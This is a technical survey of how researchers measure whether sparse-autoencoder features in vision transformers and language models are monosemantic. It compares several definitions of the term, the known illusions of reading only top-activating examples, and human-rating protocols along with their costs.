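# Measuring how monosemantic sparse-dictionary features are in vision models and in language models

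## Sparse dictionaries and what it means for a feature to be monosemantic

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, stands for one concept, such as dogs, polka dots or text in Arabic script. Many papers use "latents" instead of "features", and some use "neurons" for both the features and the units of the original network. A feature is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones.

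SAEs became popular for interpreting language models, and researchers have since applied them to image encoders, networks that turn a picture into vectors for other programs to use. Two very common choices are CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. The SAE training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and a small number of active features, but it doesn't specify what a concept is. People therefore have to check afterwards whether the features are monosemantic, and the answer depends a good deal on what they count as one concept.

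### How images and text become activation vectors

Most image encoders in this literature are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The network cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into squares of $P \times P$ pixels, which makes $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A learned linear map turns each patch's pixel values into a vector of fixed length $d$ (768 in the "Base" size), and the network adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence. The network also puts a vector that belongs to no patch, the class (CLS) token, at the front of the sequence. In every layer, self-attention mixes information between all these vectors. The CLS token's final state therefore draws on the whole image, and the network uses it as the image's representation. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches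 gives 196 patch tokens and one CLS token.

Language models process text in the same way. A tokenizer breaks the text into words and pieces of words, each token gets a vector, and the layers update those vectors in context. Dosovitskiy and colleagues deliberately treated patches the way language models treat words, and they modelled their CLS token on the one in BERT, an earlier language model. However, a text token is usually a word or a recognisable part of one, while an image patch contains whatever falls inside a square. *Vision Conformer* (2023) points out that the grid splits anything larger than a patch at arbitrary places. Text tokens can also split meaningful units. In the small language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a single Arabic character often takes up two tokens.

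Researchers train image SAEs on either CLS tokens or patch tokens. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, worked mainly with CLIP's CLS tokens, so their features describe whole images. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained on patch tokens from CLIP and DINOv2, so each activation belongs to one square of the image. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, also trained on patches. To get one number per image, they took the feature's largest activation over all the patches, so a small dog in the corner of a street scene can produce as high a number as a close-up of a dog.

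### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

Some individual neurons in a network represent a single concept, such as the neurons in vision models that detect curves. Many others respond to a mixture of concepts. Bricken and colleagues cite a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in their own small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

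The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in tiny networks that had to represent five synthetic features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, since one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active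 together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses a pigeonhole argument to show that when there are many more features than neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron, so some neurons must respond to several. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how much carries over from their toy models to real networks.

Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons either. Bricken and colleagues also trained language models with such sparse activations that superposition was impossible, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example in which one neuron is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive situations, A to D, each have their own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$.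 If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, which lowers the average loss to $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$.

The word "neuron" is also used loosely. Where a network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, concepts have some reason to line up with the coordinates, and Elhage and colleagues reserve "neuron" for coordinates of this kind. The residual stream, the running vector to which each transformer layer adds its output, has no such coordinates. Bricken and colleagues compared their features with true neurons. Pach and colleagues took most of their activations from the residual stream, where a single coordinate has no particular reason to mean anything, so beating a coordinate there is an easier test for a feature than beating a true neuron.

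### The sparse autoencoder

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries. The encoder computes the activations $z$ of $n$ features, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $i$, row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when the feature is active, the $b$ terms are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries of $z$ to zero. In the basic version, training minimises

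$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second is a charge on the total activation, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Four SAE variants recur. In the ReLU SAE, which Bricken and colleagues used, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero and the penalty keeps $z$ sparse. The TopK SAE (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*) drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$ for each input. BatchTopK (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*) keeps the $B \times k$ largest entries across a batch of $B$ inputs, so a complex input can use more features than a simple one while the average stays at $k$. The Matryoshka SAE (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*) changes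 the reconstruction term so that the first $m_1$ features must reconstruct the input on their own, as must the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. This pushes general concepts into the early features and leaves refinements to the later ones. The nesting works with any of the other three variants.

The number of features $n$ is the SAE's width, and $n/d$ is its expansion factor. L0 is the average number of features active on one input, and a feature's density is the share of inputs on which it is active. Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 features on a "Base" vision transformer, whose vectors have 768 entries, so the expansion factor is 32. If a TopK SAE of that shape keeps 32 features per patch, its L0 is 32 and its average density is 32/24,576, or about 0.13% of patches. A collection of 50,000 images has 9.8 million patches, so an average feature is active on roughly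 12,800 of them. Those patches could fill 65 images, or they could be spread one each across 12,800 images, about a quarter of the collection. Density and L0 therefore depend on whether they are measured per patch or per image.

No term in the equations measures whether a feature is meaningful. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by holding a direction for every possible activation, yet would have no interesting structure. Chiaburu and colleagues argue more generally that a large dictionary, sparse activations and nearly orthogonal directions may be necessary for features that people can understand, but are not sufficient.

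### Five readings of "monosemantic"

A feature is usually called monosemantic if it responds to one concept, but "concept" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature of the input. The first, any function of the input, is too loose because it admits "cat plus car". The second, a property that people understand, is too narrow because a network may detect structure that people do not yet understand. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular. In practice, researchers measure properties that should accompany monosemanticity, and they have at least five to choose from.

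One way to define a monosemantic feature is by similarity, meaning that the inputs that activate it are alike. Pach and colleagues use this definition, and their MonoSemanticity score (MS) averages the similarity of pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both activate the feature. The score doesn't require a verbal description of the feature. Another way is by naming, where a person or a model looks at activating examples and writes a short description that fits them.

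A stricter test is to have someone predict, from the description alone, how strongly the feature will respond to new inputs. The autointerpretability score (AIS), which Chiaburu and colleagues adapted from text to image patches, is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. A description can fit every example shown and still be much too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a language-model feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word *stop*" scored high because the test had few sentences in which "stop" occurs and the feature stays off. In their terms, the explanation has good recall (it covers the cases where the feature fires) but poor precision (it also covers many where the feature doesn't fire).

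Location means that the activation falls on the part of the input where the concept is. This applies only to features on patches or text tokens, since a CLS token has no position in the image. Annotation means that the feature agrees with labels that people drew up independently of it. Bricken and colleagues tested this by using Unicode ranges to label Arabic script automatically, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the labels and their Arabic feature over 40 million tokens. For images, the labels can come from datasets in which people have marked objects or the parts of birds.

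### Where the readings disagree

The verdicts in the table follow from the definitions, not from an experiment, though several of the features have real counterparts.

| Feature | Inputs alike | Can be named | Can be predicted | Can be located | Matches annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dogs | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | If "dog" is a label |
| Golden retrievers | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the name is narrow enough | Yes | If breeds are labels |
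| One texture on many objects | Patches yes, whole images no | Yes | Yes, from patches | Yes | Only with texture labels |
| A fixed position in the image | No | Only if the rater sees where it fires | Yes, given the position | Yes | No labels, but easy to compute |
| "The" in mathematical prose | The words yes, the passages loosely | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Only by combining labels |
| Strong examples agree, weak ones are mixed | At the top | Yes | At the top | At the top | At the top |

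Dogs and golden retrievers are both single concepts, and a feature for either would be easy to name. But golden retrievers look more alike than dogs in general do, so a similarity score will rank the golden retriever feature higher, and it will favour dictionaries that split general concepts into specific ones. Wide SAEs do this a lot. Bussmann and colleagues describe how a feature for punctuation marks splits into features for full stops, commas and question marks, which are each easy to interpret, while the general feature disappears. Scores based on prediction have the opposite problem, because they can miss that a label is too broad. If someone labels the golden retriever feature "dogs", the label will do well in a test against random pictures, since few of them contain any dog. The error shows up only when the test includes other dogs, such as poodles.

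Bussmann and colleagues also give a text example of a subtler failure, known as absorption. They trained SAEs of several widths on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the 300-feature SAE, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the 1,000-feature SAE, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate feature fired on that name instead. An image dictionary could likewise contain a feature that fires on all dogs except golden retrievers. Its activating images would look alike and the label "dogs" would seem right, so only a test on golden retrievers would reveal the exception. The Matryoshka loss reduced absorption in Bussmann and colleagues' experiments, although *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that separate training runs may still learn different features.

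Polka dots are a clear concept, and Pach and colleagues found a CLIP feature for them, but pictures of a polka-dot dress, mug and mushroom have little else in common. Whether such pictures are measured as similar depends on whether one compares patches or whole images, and on how much weight the comparing network gives to texture relative to objects. Abstract concepts raise the same problem. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that fires on car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes, while the closest feature in their DINOv2 dictionary did not fire reliably on the same pictures. Pach and colleagues use DINOv2 by default to measure how similar two images are, so a crash feature may well score badly more because of DINOv2 than because of the feature itself.

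A vision model could in principle have a feature that fires on the top-left patch of every image, because the network adds position to every patch vector at the start. This feature would be about as monosemantic as a feature can be, but it would fail the similarity test completely because its activating images are all the images. A rater who sees the images without the location of the activation could not identify the feature, and neither could a model that predicts activations from captions of patches, unless it also gets the patches' coordinates. The feature's density would be 1/196 (about 0.5%) measured over patches and 100% measured over images. For text, Gao and colleagues test whether a feature depends on position by inserting a padding token at the beginning of the passage and checking whether this affects the feature.

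Text has awkward cases too. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose, where it introduces noun phrases like "the denominator". Its strongest examples all contain that word, but the passages otherwise share only a subject. The description is mostly accurate, though the feature also fires on "special" and "this" when a noun phrase follows. Isolating it would require both a tagger that marks "the" as a determiner and a label for mathematics. Such features are common, and one of the larger dictionaries in that work has over a hundred that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context.

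A feature for "the, in mathematics" could be counted as one concept or two. Bussmann and colleagues call the general problem composition. An SAE may merge "red" and "triangle" into a single "red triangle" feature, because sparsity favours one active feature over two. The pictures that activate this feature are alike, the label "red triangle" predicts its activations well, and it fires in the right place. Separate annotations for colour and shape are needed to show that the dictionary has joined two things that the encoder may well represent separately.

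The last row of the table describes a very common sort of feature. Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature is active, but the share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. Calling the feature polysemantic would be harsh, because most of its total activation still comes from Arabic text and large activations have more effect on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature could be inconsistent at low activations because it points at a slight angle to the ideal direction. Still, a rater who sees only the strongest activations would disagree with one who sees only the weakest about whether the feature is monosemantic. The type of SAE also matters. Gao and colleagues report that TopK makes random activating examples more monosemantic because it sets small activations to zero,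 so some of the improvement comes from removing the activations that are least consistent.

### Why the strongest examples can mislead

The quickest way to interpret a feature is to look at the few inputs that activate it most. The classic warning against relying on this method predates SAEs and concerns neurons in a language model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, took the final CLS vector of each, and found the ten sentences from each collection that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs, the top sentences from a Wikipedia-based collection opened with dates and described events, and the top sentences from a collection of novels described people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. A reader who saw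 only one of these lists would have thought the neuron had a clear meaning.

To test how general the effect was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the 25 neurons, compared with 14% of the 29 random sets. They also found one for 82% of 33 random directions in BERT's activation space. Random directions are not expected to encode concepts, so this result weakens the case that finding a pattern shows a neuron encodes one. Across the four collections, the average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns.

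Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. The first is that each collection covers a narrow slice of possible English and occupies its own region of BERT's space, so a simple linear classifier can tell the four apart with high accuracy. The second is that BERT places similar sentences close together within a region, so the sentences farthest out along any direction are likely to be neighbours that share a topic, whether or not the direction means anything. The third is the annotators, who varied widely in how readily they saw patterns, from about 0.6 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

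The first two sources of the illusion are geometric and not specific to language. An image encoder that places similar pictures close together should therefore be prone to the same illusion, and Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested looking for it there. SAEs on CLS tokens come closest to their set-up. Agreement among the top images is thus weak evidence for a feature until someone has tested a random direction the same way.

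Bricken and colleagues had found in their earlier work that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic at high activations but respond to a mix of inputs at lower ones. They therefore divided each feature's activation range into eleven equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. This covers weak activations, but a narrow collection of inputs can still make every interval look consistent.

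Hand-picked examples can instead make a feature look more specific than it is. Stevens and colleagues searched their DINOv2 dictionary for a "Brazil" feature and found one that fired on the Brazilian pictures they had chosen. But the pictures that activated it most strongly in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were of lamps, and they concluded that it does not reliably detect Brazilian imagery. The Brazil feature they found in CLIP did better. It fired on Rio de Janeiro's cityscape, the national flag and the tile pattern of the Copacabana pavement, but not on Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina, which a feature for South America in general should have picked up.

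## Human judgement of features

Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they trusted no metric more than human judgement, and researchers still use people to check automatic scores. Depending on the study, participants rate whether a feature makes sense, pick out the input that activates it, point to where it fires, or describe it in words. Ratings are the usual method for text features. Tasks with right and wrong answers come mostly from vision research, and researchers using them found a problem with confidence that also affects ratings.

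### Ratings of text features

To compare features with neurons, Bricken and colleagues had a member of their team, Adam Jermyn, score a random sample of both without knowing which was which. For each one, he formed an interpretation from the tokens that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely to come next. He then gave up to 3 points for his confidence in the interpretation, up to 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it, up to 3 for how well the likely next tokens fitted it, and up to 3 for how specific it was. He could add a point if some of the next tokens didn't fit but their effects were clearly separate in size from those of the tokens that did. He couldn't add it to full marks for next tokens, so the maximum was 14.

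Jermyn scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, though "very subjectively". Strong activations fitted the interpretations better than weak ones. The 12-point gap is hard to dismiss, but the scores come from one rater, who was also an author, and don't show how far a second rater would have agreed. Before the scoring, the team had excluded 460 of the dictionary's 4,096 features because they were never or almost never active.

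Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the rubric with a single question. They wanted to know whether features from their new gated SAE, which computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, were as interpretable as those from an ordinary ReLU SAE. Raters saw the features in random order, in nearly all cases without knowing which SAE, layer or part of the model they came from. They answered yes, maybe or no to whether some explanation fitted the feature's behaviour, particularly on its strongest examples, and wrote the explanation down. Five raters judged 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B.

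Rajamanoharan and colleagues paired each of 171 gated features with an ordinary one from the same layer and the same part of the model, and the same rater judged both. With no counted as 0, maybe as 1 and yes as 2, the gated features scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26, p = 0.06). They concluded that the gated features were at least comparable to the ordinary ones, but could not say that they were better. With only three possible answers, 342 ratings were too few to distinguish two fairly similar SAEs.

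*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) kept the same three answers but instead asked whether a feature was "mostly monosemantic". Five raters saw examples from the feature's whole range of activation. Each rater judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 9B, for a total of 405 ratings. The SAEs were gated, TopK or JumpReLU, and in the JumpReLU type each feature has its own learned threshold. The three types got similar ratings. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which released a large collection of SAEs, relied on the same ratings.

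The change of wording matters for features like the Arabic one, which are consistent only at high activations. Neither study included neurons or random directions, so their results don't show how often people would have answered yes for a meaningless direction. It could be often, because Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators readily found patterns in random directions.

People also help to validate automatic scores. Pach and colleagues ran a user study for the MonoSemanticity score, and Chiaburu and colleagues ran a survey for their image version of AIS. For text, three annotators in *C²R* (2026) read explanations of 30 features and predicted where the features would be active. Each made 450 predictions, or 15 per feature. They agreed with the model judge, GPT-5-mini, 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the human and model scores was 0.74. The study checked the judge, so this agreement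 is only indirect evidence about the features.

### The same ratings for vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compares human ratings of features and neurons. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained to classify labelled photographs. For each layer, they drew 640 features and neurons at random, hid which were which, and used images to rate each one yes (1), maybe (0.5) or no (0), with a brief explanation. Because they knew the field and might favour features, they also recruited 16 undergraduate and graduate students with no special knowledge of interpretability, who each spent about two hours on the same task. Both groups rated features significantly higher than neurons in every layer.

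The researchers cite the two text studies and *Gemma Scope* as their protocol, and the blinding, the three answers and the written explanation do match, but the raters were shown different material. The raters in *Jumping Ahead* saw examples from the full range of activation, whereas the image raters saw the images and patches on which the feature was most active. A feature that is consistent only at its highest activations would therefore pass more easily in the image study. The image raters also saw class labels and a readout of the classes that the feature's direction favours. The text studies compared types of SAE with one another and used expert raters, while the image study compared features with neurons and relied partly on students. Because of these differences, comparing the studies' average ratings does not show whether images or text have the more interpretable features.

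The comparison with neurons is also an easier test for features than it sounds, because the "neurons" here appear to be single coordinates of the residual stream and not true neurons. Still, the students' agreement with the researchers shows that the preference for features doesn't depend on knowing what an SAE feature normally looks like.

Adding patches to the display was sensible because features in the early layers often fire on only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so the whole image gives little clue to what they respond to. One first-layer feature, for example, detects L-shaped corners only when they fit neatly into the patch grid, without a grid line cutting through them. With the patches in view, raters found the early and late layers more interpretable than the middle ones, where features stood for things like vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects.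 These may be good concepts, but they take a person some effort to see.

The researchers then labelled 200 features in each layer of the three encoders, about 6,600 in total. Some are real position features, which in the early layers fire on particular rows, columns or single patches, whatever the picture shows. To find these automatically, the researchers measured the mutual information between a feature's activity and the patch's position, which is how much knowing the position helps predict whether the feature is active.

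### Choosing between two images

When raters judge a feature by answering yes or no, their answers aren't checked against anything. Borowski and colleagues (2021) instead used a test with a right answer, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the same test to compare nine vision models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. On one side of the screen, the participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit, and on the other, nine that activate it least. Between them are two new images, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and the participant picks the one they think activates the unit more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

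Zimmermann and colleagues drew 84 units at random from each vision model, and 30 people judged each unit. The units were channels of convolutional networks and neurons in the feed-forward layers of vision transformers, not SAE features. The published dataset covers 767 units and contains more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 crowd workers. About 76,000 of those responses passed all the quality checks. People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Larger networks and larger training sets made no practical difference, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

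For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same reference images but drew the new images from less extreme parts of the unit's activation range, starting with the 99th percentile. Even this first step made people much less accurate, and they were close to guessing when the reference images were synthetic pictures optimised to activate the unit. The units that people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, which suggests that the harder images were not simply showing a second meaning of the unit. People had mostly learned what the extreme images look like, which is the same weakness that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in lists of top sentences.

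Another weakness is that participants can use the nine images that don't activate the unit to choose by elimination. If several of them show corn, and so does one of the two new images, a participant can pick the other new image without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. For two of Zimmermann and colleagues' networks, they replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000, which carry little or no information about the unit. If elimination didn't help, accuracy should have dropped to 50%. It was 60.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network (2,480 trials, 62 participants), and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials, 46 participants), both significantly above chance.

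In the original results, ResNet-50 led ViT-B/32 by 83% to 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and get the opposite order, with ResNet-50 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its own. This reversal disappears if the gains are instead measured as a share of the points available above each baseline. People gained 57.5% of the 40 points available for ResNet-50 and 56.9% of the 46.4 available for ViT-B/32, which is practically a tie. The control therefore doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable network, but it does show that a three-point lead on this test means very little, because the amount people can get by elimination varies by more than that between networks.

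### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that have no wrong answer to eliminate, and used them to test SAE features from six vision transformers. Two of the transformers were supervised, one small (ViT-S) and one Base-sized (ViT-B). The other four were general-purpose, Base-sized encoders. CLIP and SigLIP were trained with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone. For each encoder, they trained a TopK SAE on the patch tokens of its final representation, with 38 active features per patch and an expansion factor of 10. Each Base-sized encoder had 7,680 features and ViT-S had 3,840, so the dictionaries of the five Base-sized encoders had equal width and L0.

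The researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories. For each photograph and encoder, they chose the three features that contributed most to a simple classifier's prediction, rather than sampling features at random. They excluded features that were active on more than 10% of patches. This gave 1,677 trials per encoder, but the same feature could be chosen for several photographs, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B.

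In both tasks, the participant studies a synthetic image and nine real images that strongly activate the feature, along with a heatmap for each real image that marks the area responsible. The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. In the first task, the participant then sees a new image and clicks where the feature should be. In the second, the participant writes a short description of the feature and rates their confidence in it from 1 to 5.

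To score a click, Colin and colleagues look up the heatmap value at that point and compute $p$, the share of the image's pixels with a value no higher than that. They do the same for the heatmap's mean value, which gives $p_\mu$. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so that the coldest point scores about 0, a point of average heat scores 0.5, and the hottest point scores 1. Take a feature for dogs' ears. The ears fill a small part of the picture and pull the mean up, so that 70% of the pixels lie below it and $p_\mu = 0.7$. A click near an ear, on a pixel hotter than 94% of the image, scores $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.24/0.3 = 0.9$. A click on the dog's back, at $p = 0.35$, scores $0.5 \times 0.35/0.7 = 0.25$.

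Random clicking doesn't average 0.5 on every feature, although Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance. The formula's average over all the pixels is $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, which equals 0.5 only when the mean is also the median, and is 0.4 for the dogs' ears. Scores are therefore slightly too low for features that fire in a small area. It would be a more serious problem if people click on the main object whenever they are unsure, because the features were chosen for their importance in classifying photographs and will often lie on that object. The instructions warned participants about this, but the paper doesn't report running the clicking task with uninformative examples, the control that revealed the flaw in the forced-choice test.

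Descriptions get two scores. Plausibility measures how well a description fits the images. CLIP embeds the description and a small crop from each of the nine images, centred where the feature is most active, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the description and the crops. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, according to a text encoder. Plausibility ranges only from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with images from the wrong feature average 0.19.

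About 440 people took part. Colin and colleagues analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the practice trials and attention checks and met a time limit. The table gives the median scores for clicks and descriptions, and participants' average confidence. The second row gives the scores for the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, HSIC.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
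|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Labels | Labels | Images | Images | Captions | Captions |
| Clicks, RISE (%) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Clicks, HSIC (%) | 69.2 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 57.8 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

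The supervised ViT-B beat all four general-purpose encoders of its size on clicks, plausibility and agreement. Colin and colleagues conclude that these newer encoders have less interpretable features. The order is fairly consistent, but the size of the gap varies more. ViT-B leads the best of the four by 6.3 points with the RISE heatmaps and by only 1.4 points with HSIC, and the small supervised model falls behind both CLIP and DINOv3. The gaps in plausibility are also narrow, though ViT-B stayed ahead of the other Base-sized encoders when six other image-text models scored it.

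The choice of features may also have favoured the supervised encoders, because the study picked the features that matter most for naming the objects in photographs, which is what those encoders were trained to do. Features that CLIP uses for the mood of a scene or the text on a sign would rarely get into the sample. The results are therefore good evidence about the features that the encoders use to classify ImageNet photographs, but weaker evidence about their dictionaries as a whole.

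Colin and colleagues checked whether differences between the SAEs could explain the order. SigLIP's SAE reconstructed its activations best but scored worst or nearly worst with people, while the SAEs for ViT-S and ViT-B reconstructed equally well but differed by almost six points in click score. They also trained every SAE again from a different random start. For DINOv2, 84% of the original features had a close match in the second dictionary, compared with 50% for CLIP. DINOv2 still had the lowest click score, so a feature can evidently be stable even if people can't find it in a picture.

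### What goes with a high score, and why confidence does not

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation, positive or negative, between the three human scores for an encoder's features and the encoder's performance at classifying images, segmenting them or grouping patches into objects. With six encoders, however, only a very strong correlation could have reached significance.

One such relationship did appear. Encoders whose features fire in a small part of the image scored higher, with correlations of 0.91 for clicks, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. The measure of locality is the Hoyer index of the heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels,

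$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|x\|_1 / \|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

which is 0 when all pixels have the same value and 1 when a single pixel has all the activation. A feature that is equally active over a quarter of the picture and silent elsewhere gets about 0.5, and one confined to 1% of the picture gets about 0.9. The explanation that Colin and colleagues offer is that a small hot area shows people what to look at, whereas a broad one leaves them to guess what its parts have in common. DINOv3, whose training deliberately encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on clicks.

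The click score and the locality index both come from RISE heatmaps, which could account for some of that correlation. Agreement between descriptions is scored without the heatmaps, and its correlation with locality is lower but still strong. A result from Zimmermann and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this. Using the forced-choice test on neurons and channels, they found no reliable relationship between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people did on it. But they compared individual units, while Colin and colleagues compared the averages of whole encoders. Locality and interpretability could easily differ between encoders for the same reason, without locality making any one feature easier to understand.

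The other candidate is agreement with people about broad categories. Colin and colleagues used human judgements of which objects are alike, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Encoders that matched these judgements more closely scored higher on all three measures, with correlations of about 0.85. Matching people on fine distinctions, such as the similarity of two species of butterfly, made no difference, and neither did attending to the same parts of an image as people do. A second dataset of broad judgements gave weaker, non-significant correlations. The study tested nine such properties against three scores on six encoders, so a few p-values around 0.03 could arise by chance, and I would treat this finding as a lead to follow up.

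Average confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features (3.68 out of 5), although DINOv2 came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Confidence differed little between encoders, so DINOv2's first place may not mean much, but the ratings did not reflect how hard its features were to find and describe.

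In yes, maybe and no ratings, a rater who answers yes is mostly reporting confidence that an explanation exists, and the explanation they have in mind may be wrong. Three of the 14 points in Bricken and colleagues' rubric are also for confidence. This problem probably doesn't account for large differences in ratings, such as the one between features and neurons, but it may account for small differences between encoders or between types of SAE. A high average rating could also come from features that people name easily but wrongly.

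### Costs, and use on text

The figures below are payments to participants, or the amount of work where a study doesn't give payments. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, or $3.60 per unit. Colin and colleagues paid each participant $2.95, or about $1,300 in total for some 5,900 features.

| Task | What it measures | Cost | Use on text |
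|---|---|---|---|
| 14-point rubric | One expert's view of a feature's inputs and effects | 412 intervals scored by hand | Designed for text |
| Yes, maybe or no | Belief that an explanation exists | 342 and 405 ratings for text; 16 students for two hours each for images | Yes, with a different display |
| Choice of two inputs | Telling strong inputs from weak ones | About $3.60 per unit | Yes, but SAE features need other weak examples |
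| Clicking | Finding where the feature fires | About $0.22 per feature, including descriptions | Needs a new score |
| Describing | Fit and agreement of descriptions | Included above | Agreement yes, plausibility no |

The clicking method is inexpensive because it asks few people about each feature. In a pilot with 80 DINOv2 neurons, Colin and colleagues found that testing more units improved the estimate of an encoder's average faster than testing each unit more often. Most features in the main study therefore got only one to three clicks. That is enough to compare encoders, but judging whether a particular feature is monosemantic takes something closer to the 30 responses per unit that Zimmermann and colleagues collected.

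The rubric is the hardest method to adapt from text to images. Three of its 14 points depend on the next tokens that a feature makes likely, and encoders like CLIP and DINOv2 don't predict tokens. For a supervised classifier, those points could depend on the image classes that a feature makes likely.

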